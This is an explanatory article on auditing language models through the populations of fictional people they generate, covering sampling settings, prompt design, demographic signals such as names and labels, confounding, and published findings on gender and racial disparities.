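# Auditing language models through the people they generate: simulated populations and demographic disparities

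## What it means to audit a model through the people it invents

People often ask large language models to describe somebody who does not exist, such as a typical customer, a minor character in a novel or a patient for a medical seminar. The model usually adds details that the request left out, such as the customer's job or the patient's drinking habit. A single reply can't show a pattern, but with several thousand, a researcher can count how often the model gave women one kind of job and men another. To audit a model this way, the researcher has it describe many people, turns each description into a row of data and compares the groups, much as a statistician would compare women and men in a census.

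### How one prompt gives many people

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model scores every token in a fixed vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. A step called decoding then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of a text ending in "The study found that". A model might give "participants" a probability of 8%, "women" 6%, "men" 5%, "students" 3%, and thousands of other tokens smaller probabilities.

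These probabilities depend on everything already written. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) points out that "home" is likely to follow "Can you come" and "bananas" is unlikely to, while "bananas" is the likelier of the two after "Can you eat". A distribution lists the possible values and how often each occurs. A conditional distribution is the list that applies once some other fact is given, such as the distribution of incomes among women. A language model is a conditional distribution over next tokens, so changing "woman" to "man" near the start of a description can shift every probability after it.

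Suppose a description has reached "Dana is a 35-year-old woman who works as a", and only four words can follow: "teacher", "nurse", "bookkeeper" and "pilot". Let their scores be 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, the figures that Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, use in a worked example. The probability of word i, with score zᵢ, is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1 the four words get 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. The decoder then draws a random number between 0 and 1. Anything below 0.637 makes Dana a teacher, the stretch from there to 0.839 makes her a nurse, the next stretch up to 0.981 a bookkeeper, and the sliver that remains a pilot. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the teacher's share to 86.9%; raising T to 2 cuts it to 45.3%.

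Each sampled word affects the text that follows. Once the model has written "nurse", a hospital, night shifts and a nurse's salary become more likely. Another run of the same prompt might draw "teacher" and continue with a school and a different income. With greedy decoding, where the decoder always takes the most probable token, every call would return the same Dana, barring small numerical differences in how a provider runs the model.

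### Why those people form a sample

The same reasoning extends from a word to a whole person. Given a prompt and the model's settings, every possible text has some probability. Many different texts describe a teacher who earns $48,000, and their probabilities add up to the probability of getting such a person. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over people, but there are too many possible texts to write it out. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a passage of only twenty tokens can take about 9.5 × 10⁹³ forms. An auditor can instead call the model many times and count the results. If no call includes earlier people in its context, each person is an independent draw, and the share of teachers approaches the model's probability of generating a teacher as the number of calls grows.

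In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) ask models "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" and permit two answers, yes and no. With an open-weight model, whose numerical parameters are public, a researcher can read the probabilities of the two answers directly. With a closed model, the researcher repeats the question and counts the replies. For free descriptions of people, counting is the only practical method with either kind of model.

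The auditor samples only the output of one model under one prompt and one group of settings, and changing the temperature alone moved Dana's chance of being a teacher from 45% to 87%. The frequencies in the output can also differ from those the same model would state if asked, and the output frequencies are the ones that matter to somebody who uses the output. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) includes a test in which 200 separate requests for a coin toss produced heads 85% of the time.

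The draws are also not guaranteed to resemble a human population. Statisticians have long built synthetic datasets to reproduce the main features of real ones. Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski (2024), in *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research*, note that language models are not designed to do this, since their makers train them to predict the next piece of text.

### Eight generated people

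Take this prompt: "Describe a 35-year-old woman who lives in Ohio. Mention her education, her job and her yearly income." The auditor sends it four times, then sends it four more times with "man" and "his". The model under audit is the generator, and one of its replies might read:

*Dana, 35, lives in Columbus with two cats. She has a bachelor's degree, teaches at an elementary school and earns $48,000 a year.*

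An annotator, which may be a person, a program or a second language model, reads the reply and records the facts: woman, bachelor's, teacher, 48,000. The cats drop out, because the auditor has no column for them. Dana is now one generated person and one observation. The eight rows, all invented for illustration, look like this:

| Person | Sex | Education | Job | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Woman | Bachelor's | Teacher | $48,000 |
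| 2 | Woman | Bachelor's | Nurse | $62,000 |
| 3 | Woman | High school | Shop assistant | $30,000 |
| 4 | Woman | Bachelor's | Teacher | $52,000 |
| 5 | Man | Bachelor's | Engineer | $84,000 |
| 6 | Man | High school | Electrician | $58,000 |
| 7 | Man | High school | Truck driver | $50,000 |
| 8 | Man | Bachelor's | Engineer | $80,000 |

Sex, age and state are specified attributes because the prompt fixes them. Education, job and income are open attributes, which the generator had to supply. Sex is also the protected attribute, the characteristic whose groups the audit compares. This is typically a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. A covariate is any recorded variable that describes a generated person.

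A gap is the difference between two groups in the average or frequency of a covariate. In the notation of Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, it is

E[Y | X = x₁] − E[Y | X = x₀]

where X is the protected attribute, Y the covariate of interest and E the average. The women average $48,000 and the men $68,000, so the gap, women minus men, is −$20,000. For a yes-or-no covariate the average is simply a share: three of the four women have a degree and two of the four men, a gap of 25 percentage points in the women's favour.

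The pay gap is wider when we also condition on education. Among graduates, the women average $54,000 and the men $82,000, a gap of $28,000. Among non-graduates, the women average $30,000 and the men $54,000, a gap of $24,000. Both exceed the overall gap of $20,000 because the generator gave degrees to more of the women than the men, which hid part of the pay disparity. These figures are fragile because there are only eight people. If the model had made person 3 a second nurse earning $62,000, the overall gap would have shrunk to $12,000.

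Actual audits follow the same steps with far more people. Plečko draws 8,192 people from each of three American surveys. In one version, he gives the model a respondent's race, sex and age and asks for a story that mentions education, income and monthly marijuana use. In his example, the story is about Sophia, a 24-year-old White woman with a degree in environmental science and a part-time job in an outdoor-gear shop. A second language model extracts from the story a bachelor's degree, an income of $30,000 to $39,999, and a 1 for monthly use.

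An auditor can also leave the protected attribute out of the prompt. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used prompts that named only an occupation and the United States, and collected over 1.5 million profiles from four older-generation models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5. The model then fills in gender and race, and the auditor measures the composition, which is the share of each group among the generated people. The generated housekeepers, for instance, were almost all Hispanic.

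### Two activities that resemble it

Two other kinds of research involving language models and demographic groups look much like this one, but the three differ in who supplies which facts.

In a simulated survey, a model uses a real person's record to answer as that person would. Argyle and colleagues wrote a short first-person backstory for each of thousands of participants in American political surveys, gave it to GPT-3 and had the model do what the participant had done, such as listing four words that describe Democrats. They named the technique silicon sampling. Four years later, it has reached established pollsters. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) report in *Necessary for What?* that Pew Research Center built "digital twins" of its panelists this year from their demographic profiles and earlier answers.

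A simulated survey is used to learn about people, and it succeeds when its answers match theirs. Argyle and colleagues wrote the model's joint probability of a vote and a backstory as P(V | B) × P(B), where P(V | B) is how somebody with backstory B votes and P(B) is how common that backstory is. They expected GPT-3's own P(B) to be wrong, because internet users are not a cross-section of the electorate, so they replaced it with backstories from a nationally representative survey. The model's own P(B) is a large part of what an audit of generated people is meant to measure.

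In a decision test, the auditor gives the model complete descriptions of people and asks only for a decision about each. For example, the auditor might provide Dana's whole row and ask whether to grant her a loan, then repeat the question with "woman" changed to "man". Plečko describes the corresponding arrangement as the standard machine learning setting, in which the real world provides everything about a person except the outcome. Such a test cannot reveal that a generator tends to give women lower-paid jobs, because the auditor has already filled in the jobs. The table of eight people, meanwhile, contains no information about loan decisions.

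Findings about one activity do not carry over to another. Wang and colleagues found that when models answered surveys on behalf of real respondents, they made groups look more alike than they are. The models preserved differences in savings and debts but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes towards government and inequality. van der Linden and colleagues found the opposite tendency in generated workers, whose occupations were more segregated by race and gender than those of real workers. The two studies do not conflict, because they used different models and measured different things, but anyone who used the persona audit to predict the results of simulated surveys would have been wrong.

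### Origins and uses

Three earlier studies measured the words, topics or tone of generated text, whereas newer audits record facts about each generated person. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, had GPT-2 complete openings such as "The woman worked as" and found more negative completions about occupation for women, Black people and gay people. Lucy and Bamman (2021), in *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, studied whole stories, where the same opening sentence could produce a female main character on one run and a male one on the next. Family and appearance were more common in stories about female characters, and politics and war in stories about male characters. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, collected 2,700 self-descriptions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for fifteen combinations of race and gender.

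The simplest reason to audit a model this way is that people use the output. van der Linden and colleagues list design research, product development and creative writing among the uses of such text. A lecturer who asks for twenty patient cases also gets a small population, even if no one tallies its demographics. Developers now use generated people in bulk. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes Nemotron-Personas, a collection that supplies training data, simulated users and test populations for other AI systems. Its designers base the demographics on official statistics. An unchecked collection can differ greatly from the public it is meant to represent. The 743,010 profiles in *PersonaFactory* (2026) are younger, better educated and more comfortable with digital technology than a representative population, and their occupations cluster around students and technology jobs.

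Free text can also expose associations that a more direct test, such as asking the model whether it agrees with an insult, would miss. Cheng and colleagues first checked the model-generated self-descriptions against a published list of stereotypes about Black people. Only favourable or neutral words from the list, such as "tall" and "athletic", appeared, while words such as "criminal" and "lazy" never did. The overall tone was positive, averaging 0.83 for GPT-4 on a scale from −1 to 1, so a screen for hostile language would have passed these texts. Yet "resilient" and "resilience" appeared mainly in descriptions of women of colour, especially Black women, and "petite" and "almond-shaped" distinguished the descriptions of Asian women.

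*Once Upon a Bias* (2026), a study of children's stories, cites a 2025 result in which standard bias metrics showed no significant correlation with the long-form metrics examined, on realistic tasks that included bedtime stories. A good score on a short test is therefore poor evidence about stories, although the result doesn't show which measure is better. Disparities can also run in an unexpected direction. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) describes an analysis of ChatGPT stories in which women were overrepresented in stereotypically female fields and also in some stereotypically male ones, perhaps because of the developer's efforts to avoid bias.

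## Deciding which attributes to fix and how to signal them

The Ohio prompts fixed sex, age and state, and left education, job and income open. An auditor could just as well fix the job and leave sex open, and would then learn something different about the same generator.

### Three designs

In the simplest design, the auditor fixes the group, for example by asking for women and for men, and records the attributes left to the generator. This estimates P(covariate | group), which describes the kind of life the generator gives to members of each group. Plečko's stories about people of stated race, sex and age follow this design. Because the auditor decides how many people each group gets, even a group that the generator would rarely produce unprompted has a full sample.

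If the auditor fixes a role or a place and records the group, the result is P(group | role), and the question is whom the generator puts in that position. van der Linden and colleagues did this with occupations and found that nearly all the generated housekeepers were Hispanic. It doesn't follow that the generator makes most Hispanic people housekeepers. Bayes' rule connects the two quantities:

P(group | role) = P(role | group) × P(group) / P(role)

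Suppose 10% of the women a generator produces are nurses, and 2% of the men. If half of its people are women, 83% of its nurses are women. If only 30% of its people are women, the figure drops to 68%, although a woman's chance of being a nurse hasn't changed. This arithmetic holds only within the output of one prompt. A language model's responses to "Describe a nurse" and "Describe a woman" need not be consistent with each other, so an auditor who wants to know both how many nurses are women and how many women are nurses has to sample from both prompts.

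The auditor can also fix facts that name no demographic group, such as a set of opinions or a medical history, and record which group the model assigns to the person. This gives P(group | facts), the probability that the model generates a member of a given group when those facts are fixed.

A prompt can also leave every attribute unfixed. In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) asked twelve models to "brainstorm 20 diverse user profiles" and collected 10,000 people from each. The prompt listed eight facts to include, and the researchers measured how strongly name, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation were associated with social class, education, occupation and main interest. This kind of sample shows which groups a model generates and which traits it gives them, but it includes few people from rare groups. The word "diverse" is also an instruction, so the sample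 doesn't show what the models would generate without it.

### Groups inferred from personality answers

In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) fixed only the answers to a personality questionnaire. The questionnaire has 24 yes-or-no items, such as "Are you a worrier?", and scores four scales from 0 to 6: extraversion, neuroticism, psychoticism (a trait that psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour) and a "lie" scale for detecting people who present themselves too favourably. The researchers gave 826 completed questionnaires to five models and asked each model to write a biography of every respondent and fill in fields for age, gender, sexual orientation, race, religion, occupation, politics and location. They repeated this ten times per model. They then changed the answers so that every respondent had the highest possible psychoticism score,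 and ran that version five times.

| Generator | Women | Non-binary | White | Non-binary, psychoticism at maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 29.2% | 99.0% | 88.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.8% | 0.1% | 88.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.8% | 3.2% | 62.0% | 96.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 0.4% |

The share of women ranged from none to nine in ten, even though all five models read the same answers, so most of the variation in gender must come from the models themselves. The models differed less on race. Black people made up less than 1% of every model's population, and only Claude produced a large non-White group (35% Asian). The average age ranged from about 28 to 32. Most people lived in big American cities and worked in fields such as technology, finance, research and health. The GPT and Claude people were mostly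 agnostic and politically centrist, while most of the Llama people were Christian, and the larger Llama model made 43% of its people conservative.

GPT-4o had answered the questionnaires in an earlier study while playing Spanish university students, 655 women and 171 men with an average age of about 19. This weakens the complaint that the output is too young and too educated, since students are both. It doesn't explain the output's other problems, because the simulated students lived in Spain, not Chicago, and four in five were women. They also claimed to be unusually virtuous, with an average lie score of 5.9 out of 6, typically saying they had never cheated at a game or stolen even a pin. Real respondents would probably have given the generators more varied answers.

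The altered questionnaires produced more disturbing results. From one original set of answers, GPT-4o wrote about Alex Morgan, a 34-year-old heterosexual woman who writes for a living in Boston. After the researchers changed the answers to maximize psychoticism, it wrote about Alex Carter, a non-binary freelance artist in Portland who thinks marriage is outdated and isn't bothered by debt. Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links psychoticism to LGBTQ+ identity, and they worry that some models treat that identity as a pathology. But the prompt contained the answers and not the name of the trait, so GPT-4o and Claude may have associated unconventional opinions about marriage, drugs and rules with an unconventional identity, which would still be a stereotype, though a milder one than the researchers fear.

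### Labels, names and pronouns

An auditor who fixes the group has to choose words that signal it. A label states the group outright, as in "a Black woman". A pronoun signals gender but not race. A surname suggests ethnicity but rarely sex, so *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) adds a title to its name prompts, as in "Ms. Hernandez". A first name can suggest both sex and race.

First names also suggest things the auditor didn't intend, because fashions in names differ by decade, region and social class. If an auditor compares Mildred with Lakisha and finds that Lakisha earns more, the generator may have made Mildred a pensioner. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six locally run models fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names, and balanced the pairs to separate the effects of age and gender. Across 300,000 responses, gender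 influenced the choice most, followed by age, the popularity of the name, and then race. An auditor who doesn't balance names for age could easily report an age effect as a racial one.

Careful name lists reduce the problem. The usual first step is to keep only names that strongly signal the group. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) accepts a name if 90% of the people who bear it in the data have the attribute, then picks five names per group while controlling for the other demographic variables. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 50 names most strongly associated with each combination of race and gender from each of three sources. Choosing names strictly by race doesn't control for class, and could widen the class differences between lists if the most distinctive names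 are concentrated in one class. The auditor therefore also has to match the lists on any other attributes in the data. Birth year and popularity are easy to match in the United States, where the Social Security Administration publishes counts of baby names by year. Class is harder to match because those counts don't include the parents' income.

Using several names per group also helps. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, point out that with a single name per group, an effect of the group can't be distinguished from an effect of that particular name. Some groups have few suitable names, however. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) notes that there is no established list of first names that signal both a race and a non-binary gender, at least for some combinations, and uses unisex names such as Riley and Quinn instead. A unisex name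 doesn't indicate that someone is non-binary, so a label is the better signal here.

The main argument for using names instead of labels is that developers train models to respond carefully when a prompt mentions race or sex, and an indirect signal might not trigger that caution. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this approach to the implicit association test, which psychologists use to get around people's conscious awareness of their own biases. But *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* plausibly suggests that labels may bring out more stereotypes than names do, because texts that use the label are more often about the group as such.

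Young and Matthews tested the first idea with a decision task. They gave models pain cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex, which were either stated in a label or implied by a name. If labels were hiding a bias, it should have appeared with the names. They ran a first study on four open-weight models and a second on 24 configurations of 17 models. In both, no difference in pain ratings or opioid decisions remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, whether race and sex were stated or implied. The evidence is weaker for opioid decisions, because the first study couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. Ratings in a fixed format can also vary far less than invented lives, so trained caution could still matter for generated people.

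When names signal the attribute, a small gap may also mean that the model didn't pick up the signal. Tonneau and colleagues sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, signalling the user's race by label, first name, dialect or earlier conversation. They also asked the models to infer the user's race. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time from labels, but only 9% to 36% of the time from names, depending on the name list. Llama 3.1 8B did so 99% of the time from labels and 5% to 11% of the time from names.

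The choice of signal could reverse the conclusion. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model that Tonneau and colleagues tested, at least one signal clearly favoured Black users while another clearly favoured White users. They recommend using several signals per group and reporting the results for each signal separately. An advantage of auditing generated people is that, if the prompt supplies only a name and leaves race open, the description can show which race the generator assigned. The auditor can then compare results for people whose assigned race matches the one the name was meant to signal with results for the rest.

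### Facts that change without a mention

Even a clear label changes more about a simulated person than their group. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2025) describes this problem for simulated shoppers. When a researcher raises the price of a soft drink in an experiment with real people, the shopper's income and the prices of neighbouring products stay the same. In a simulation, the model fills in these details, and the price in the prompt influences how it does so. An expensive soft drink tends to go with an expensive shop in the text that models learn from, so the model changes the shop along with the price. Because of this confounding, a researcher who wanted the effect of price alone gets the effect of both.

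To demonstrate this, they set each of 40 supermarket products at eleven prices, from zero to double the normal price. They first had GPT-4o mini fill in blanks about the situation. When the stated price was higher, the model also gave higher values for the price the shopper paid last time, the price of a competing brand and the number of days until the product expired. They then asked the model 50 times for each product and price whether the shopper would buy, and asked about 1,000 Americans the same question. Human demand fell as the price rose, but simulated demand first rose and then fell, even when the artificial case of a free product was excluded.

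Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, give the problem a general form. Let L be the facts that the prompt holds constant, a the fact that the researcher changes, x the facts that nobody states, and Y the outcome. The average outcome in the simulation is

E[Y | a, L] = Σₓ E[Y | a, x, L] × P(x | a, L)

In a randomised experiment the last term would be P(x | L), because the assignment can't change who the participants are. But in a simulation the unstated facts depend on a, so each version of the prompt produces a different population.

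Stating more covariates in the prompt leaves the model fewer to invent, but it can also make the simulated people behave unrealistically. When Gui and Toubia added demographic details, the simulated demand curve improved but did not match the human one. When they also stated that a competing brand cost $8.26, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost $8.26 or less and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't notice the competing brand's price, but the simulated shoppers seemed to decide only by comparing the two prices.

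In a further test, Gui and Toubia compared the model's predictions with the choices of a real panel, adding facts about each person step by step. With 14 demographic facts, the predicted probability of a purchase was off by 0.225 on average. A fifteenth fact, how freely the person spends money, cut the error to 0.097. The error then mostly grew, reaching 0.203 with 25 facts. Gui and Toubia suspect that the model gave the extra facts more weight than people do in ordinary life. The test can't rule out a simpler cause, since models also tend to perform worse as prompts get longer.

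Adding detail can also make a simulation worse. Lin and colleagues had simulated respondents read one of two leading statements, then asked about matters that a statement shouldn't change, such as race and citizenship. The answers differed between the two versions, which showed that the simulated population had shifted. For several models, adding region, income, education and marital status at first made the shift larger. It shrank once the prompt also covered religion and questions close to the survey's topic. The source of the details matters too. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), which covers about a million generated people, reports a substantial bias that grew when models wrote the details themselves.

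An auditor also can't rely on telling the model that a fact is irrelevant. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, found that changing a simulated user's attitude to risk also changed the user's taste in phone-case colours. Noticeable shifts in unrelated preferences like this one occurred in 38% to 76% of the test scenarios, depending on the model, when the prompt said the user had no preference, but in at most 3.6% when it stated a definite one. To hold income constant, then, the prompt should name an income, because saying that income doesn't matter probably won't work.

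Gui and Toubia prefer a different solution. They argue that the original prompt is ambiguous because it fits two questions with different answers: what people do when somebody sets the price, and what people do when the price happens to be at that level. No model can answer both correctly from the same words. So they told the model that the price was drawn at random, and predictions improved for every model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. This method suits a researcher who wants to predict human behaviour better than it suits an audit, because a lecturer who asks for twenty patient cases doesn't say that the patients' sex was assigned at random, and a generator that is told this may write different people.

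### When the hidden change is the finding

Whether any of this is a flaw depends on what the auditor wants to know. If the question is whether the word "woman" by itself lowers the income the generator writes, then changes in education, age or occupation are a nuisance. In the eight-person example, the women's extra degrees hid part of the pay gap, so an auditor measuring the effect of the label should compare people with the same education. The Ohio prompts already held age and state constant for the same reason.

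If the auditor wants to know what the generator associates with women, the extra degrees and the jobs it gives them are both part of the answer. A prompt that gave everyone a bachelor's degree would remove a disparity before the auditor could measure it. People who use the output also encounter these differences together, because most requests for an invented person state very few facts.

For most audits it therefore makes sense to leave covariates open at first and record as many as possible. Gui and Toubia note that researchers studying real people can adjust for education after collecting the data, without having drawn anyone's attention to it. An auditor can do much the same with generated people by comparing graduates with graduates, and can later separate the direct effect of the label from the effects that run through education or occupation. If the prompt fixes education, the auditor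 can't measure the overall gap without generating a new sample. However, leaving covariates open lets the auditor adjust only for what the descriptions mention. If the output reflects an unstated assumption that the women work part-time, the auditor can detect it only with a second set of prompts that states the working hours.

With the altered questionnaires in *The Personality Trap*, the share of non-binary people GPT-4o generated rose from 29% to 89%. In an audit of what the model associates with unconventional opinions, this increase is the result. It would be a serious problem for a researcher using the same people to study how such opinions affect voting, because the two samples would differ in gender and sexual orientation as well as in their opinions.

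## Generating the people: prompt format and sampling

After choosing the attributes, the auditor must write the prompt and select the sampling settings. These choices matter a great deal because the same model can generate a varied population with one prompt and near-copies of a single person with another.

### A working prompt

The one-sentence request that produced Sophia, the part-time shop worker, was a simplified example. Plečko prints the full prompt in an appendix. For one respondent in the drug-use survey, it contains the following:

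| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Role | The model is a data generator and must follow the rules |
| Population | Adults living in the United States in 2023 |
| Rules | One narrative, no headings or lists, every fact exactly once, under 200 words |
| Known facts | Aged 30–34, female, White |
| Unknown facts | Education (six permitted levels), income (seven brackets), marijuana use last month (no, yes) |
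| Output format | The narrative between an opening and a closing "story" tag |

One reply describes Sarah, who has "a Bachelor's or higher degree in her field", earns $50,000 to $74,999 and used marijuana in the past month.

The population line makes the generated people comparable with the survey's respondents. Without it, the country and year could vary between responses, and $30,000 was worth more in 1995 than in 2023. For the census data, the line also restricts the population to people with jobs. However, the population and role lines together may push the model towards recalling statistics about American adults. A novelist who wants a minor character would write neither line, so the results may not apply to characters generated for fiction.

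The known facts state the specified attributes, and their order can matter. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) gave models 31 facts about each respondent to a European survey and always put 21 personal values last, just before the question. The paper cautions that its results may partly reflect this order.

The lists of permitted values probably carry the most risk. They make each answer match a survey code, but they also supply categories that the model might never have used. Few people would describe Sarah's degree as "Bachelor's or higher". The top income bracket covers everything above $75,000, so if the model would otherwise have given men incomes of $200,000 and women incomes of $80,000, the audit would find no gap. The order of the values can also affect the results. Education and income run from lowest to highest, and "no" comes before "yes". *The Order Effect* (2025)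 tests a question with two possible answers, "my son" and "my daughter", in both orders. An apparent gender preference can be a preference for a position in the list. An auditor can check for this by reversing or shuffling the values from call to call and seeing whether the results change.

Requiring every life story to include every fact reduces missing data, but it also makes every story mention marijuana, which a model would probably seldom do unprompted. The audit therefore measures how often the model describes people as marijuana users once the prompt has raised the subject.

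The word limit keeps the replies similar in form. Such limits are common. About 41% of the prompt entries in *Using AI for User Representation* (2025), a review of 83 persona prompts, include instructions about length. A tight limit may favour stock characters, since an unusual combination of facts takes more words to explain. Running the prompt at two lengths would be an easy way to test this guess. The tags carry little risk, and they let a program extract the story and detect replies that don't contain one.

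### Narrative, fields and the order of facts

Many auditors ask for structured fields instead of a story, usually in JSON, a text format that pairs each field's name with a value. Van der Linden and colleagues requested seven fields in this order: name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. A program can read the first five directly. A story needs an annotator, but it can reveal things the auditor didn't think to ask about, such as who has children. Amidei and colleagues combined the two by requesting a multi-paragraph biography inside a JSON reply that also had fields such as age, gender and race.

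There is little direct evidence on whether the format changes the disparities. The nearest test is in *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), which examines whether emotional stories sway eight models' decisions to approve or deny requests. The stories' effect differed by only 0.2 percentage points between JSON and free-text replies. This is weak evidence that format won't matter in an audit of generated people, where each description runs to about a hundred words rather than the one word an approval takes.

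The order of the fields matters because the model writes each value in the light of the earlier ones. For a reply with three fields,

P(name, gender, salary) = P(name) × P(gender | name) × P(salary | name, gender)

If the name field comes first, a name like "Sarah" nearly determines the gender. If salary comes first, the model instead generates a gender for someone who earns $48,000. A perfectly consistent model would produce the same population either way, since probability theory allows both orders. A language model may not, because each order is a different prompt.

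Evidence from related tasks suggests that the order in which a model writes a person's attributes often affects the result. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) reports that ordinary left-to-right models lose accuracy when they must give an answer before the reasoning for it. *Improving TabPFN's Synthetic Data Generation by Integrating Causal Structure* (2026) studies a model that fills in tables column by column, and finds that column order affects the data's quality, particularly when effects come before their causes. *A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis* (2025) describes a method that learns from real data which attributes depend on which, then trains the model to write them in that order.

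For an audit that fixes the group, a sensible default is to put attributes that are causes before their effects, for example age before education and education before income, and then to repeat part of the audit in another order. In a story, the model determines the order. If it tends to introduce women through their families and men through their jobs, different details will precede the two groups' incomes, so the auditor should record which fact came first.

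### One person per call or many

van der Linden and colleagues made each request in a separate context so that the models couldn't balance one person against another. Others save calls by asking for a batch: the prompts in *Using AI for User Representation* include requests for 15, 20 and 30 personas at once, and Cao and colleagues asked for 20. Within a batch the model sees everyone it has already written, so the tenth person depends on the first nine.

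Answers usually vary more when the model generates each one with its earlier answers in context. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) compared three ways of getting several answers: in separate calls, as a list in one reply, and one at a time with the earlier answers in context. The last two gave more diverse answers than separate calls, with similar quality.

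The extra variety can hide the disparity an auditor is looking for. Suppose a model makes 90% of its nurses women when it generates them one at a time, but writes ten women and ten men whenever someone asks for twenty. Both results are correct, but for different uses. A lecturer who wants twenty patient cases will request them in a batch, so an audit of that use should do the same. It should count each batch as one draw, because 500 batches of 20 hold less information than 10,000 people generated separately.

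### Letting a program choose the attributes

*Tag-First* (Garrido-Muñoz, Martínez-Santiago and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) uses an ordinary program rather than a language model to choose each person's attributes. The user writes a file listing the possible values of each attribute and their probabilities, and the program draws from it. One draw was a 22-year-old Hispanic woman, born in Spain and living in Africa, a conservative research assistant who had studied psychology and liked sailing. A language model then checks each person for contradictions or very improbable combinations, and the program discards anyone the model flags. The model turns the remaining people's attributes into prose descriptions, and a final check discards any description that conveys fewer than 90% of the person's attributes.

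This suits a tester who needs balanced data for some other system. Someone testing software that screens CVs, for instance, can generate equal numbers of female and male engineers and know every applicant's true attributes. It would be circular as an audit of the generator, because the jobs and incomes come from the file, so the file's author created any gap between women and men.

The language model still writes the descriptions, so its associations can affect the wording. In descriptions of 1,000 people split evenly by gender, Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues counted "dynamic" 297 times for women and 151 times for men, and "resilient" 110 times for women and 45 times for men. The model's associations can also affect the filter for improbable people. If the model flags female mechanics more often than male ones, the final population will have too few female mechanics, even if the original sample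 was fair. Comparing the attributes before and after the filter would reveal this.

### Temperature and top-p

When the model does choose the attributes, the decoder's settings affect the result. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities. Top-p removes unlikely words: the decoder ranks the words by probability, keeps the shortest list whose total reaches p, drops the rest and rescales what remains. For the four jobs that could follow "Dana is a 35-year-old woman who works as a", the settings give these probabilities:

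| Temperature | Top-p | Teacher | Nurse | Bookkeeper | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 64.9% | 20.6% | 14.5% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 81.2% | 11.9% | 6.7% | 0.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 81.4% | 12.0% | 6.7% | 0% |

In the second row, teacher and nurse total 83.9%, short of 90%. Adding bookkeeper brings the total to 98.1%, so the list stops there and leaves out pilot.

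Top-p sampling can turn a modest gap between groups into a complete absence of one group. Suppose the model gives pilot a probability of 1.9% for women and 6% for men, and top-p is 0.95. The more likely jobs total 98.1% for women, so the decoder drops pilot, but they total only 94% for men, so it keeps pilot. The audit would then find some male pilots and no female ones, although the model's ratio was about three to one.

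At temperature 1 and top-p 1, the decoder samples from the model's own distribution without changing it. Plečko used these values and describes them as mimicking real-world deployment, though a product may run with other settings. Van der Linden and colleagues left the temperature at each provider's default because most users and developers do. Auditing a model requires setting both values to 1, while auditing a product requires using that product's settings, so a report should state which it covers.

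Raising the temperature may not restore variety. If two options' scores differ by g, the odds between them at temperature T are exp(g / T). *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested GPT-4o on choices between options with stated probabilities such as 70% and 30%, and on some tasks the top two scores differed by 14 or more. For a gap of 14, odds of 70 to 30 require g / T = ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85, or a temperature near 17, but the provider's maximum was 2. At 17, the model would also sample often from the rest of its vocabulary, and the story would be gibberish. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) also finds that the standard sampling rules often fail to recover meaningful diversity.

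### Why tuned models repeat themselves

Such lopsided scores come largely from the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Developers first fine-tune the model on example replies, then usually train it on preferences between replies, and often add reinforcement learning with automatic rewards. The same study followed an open model, OLMo-2, through these stages and measured how far its choices fell from the distributions in the prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.24 in the base model and rose at each stage, to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When they ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls.

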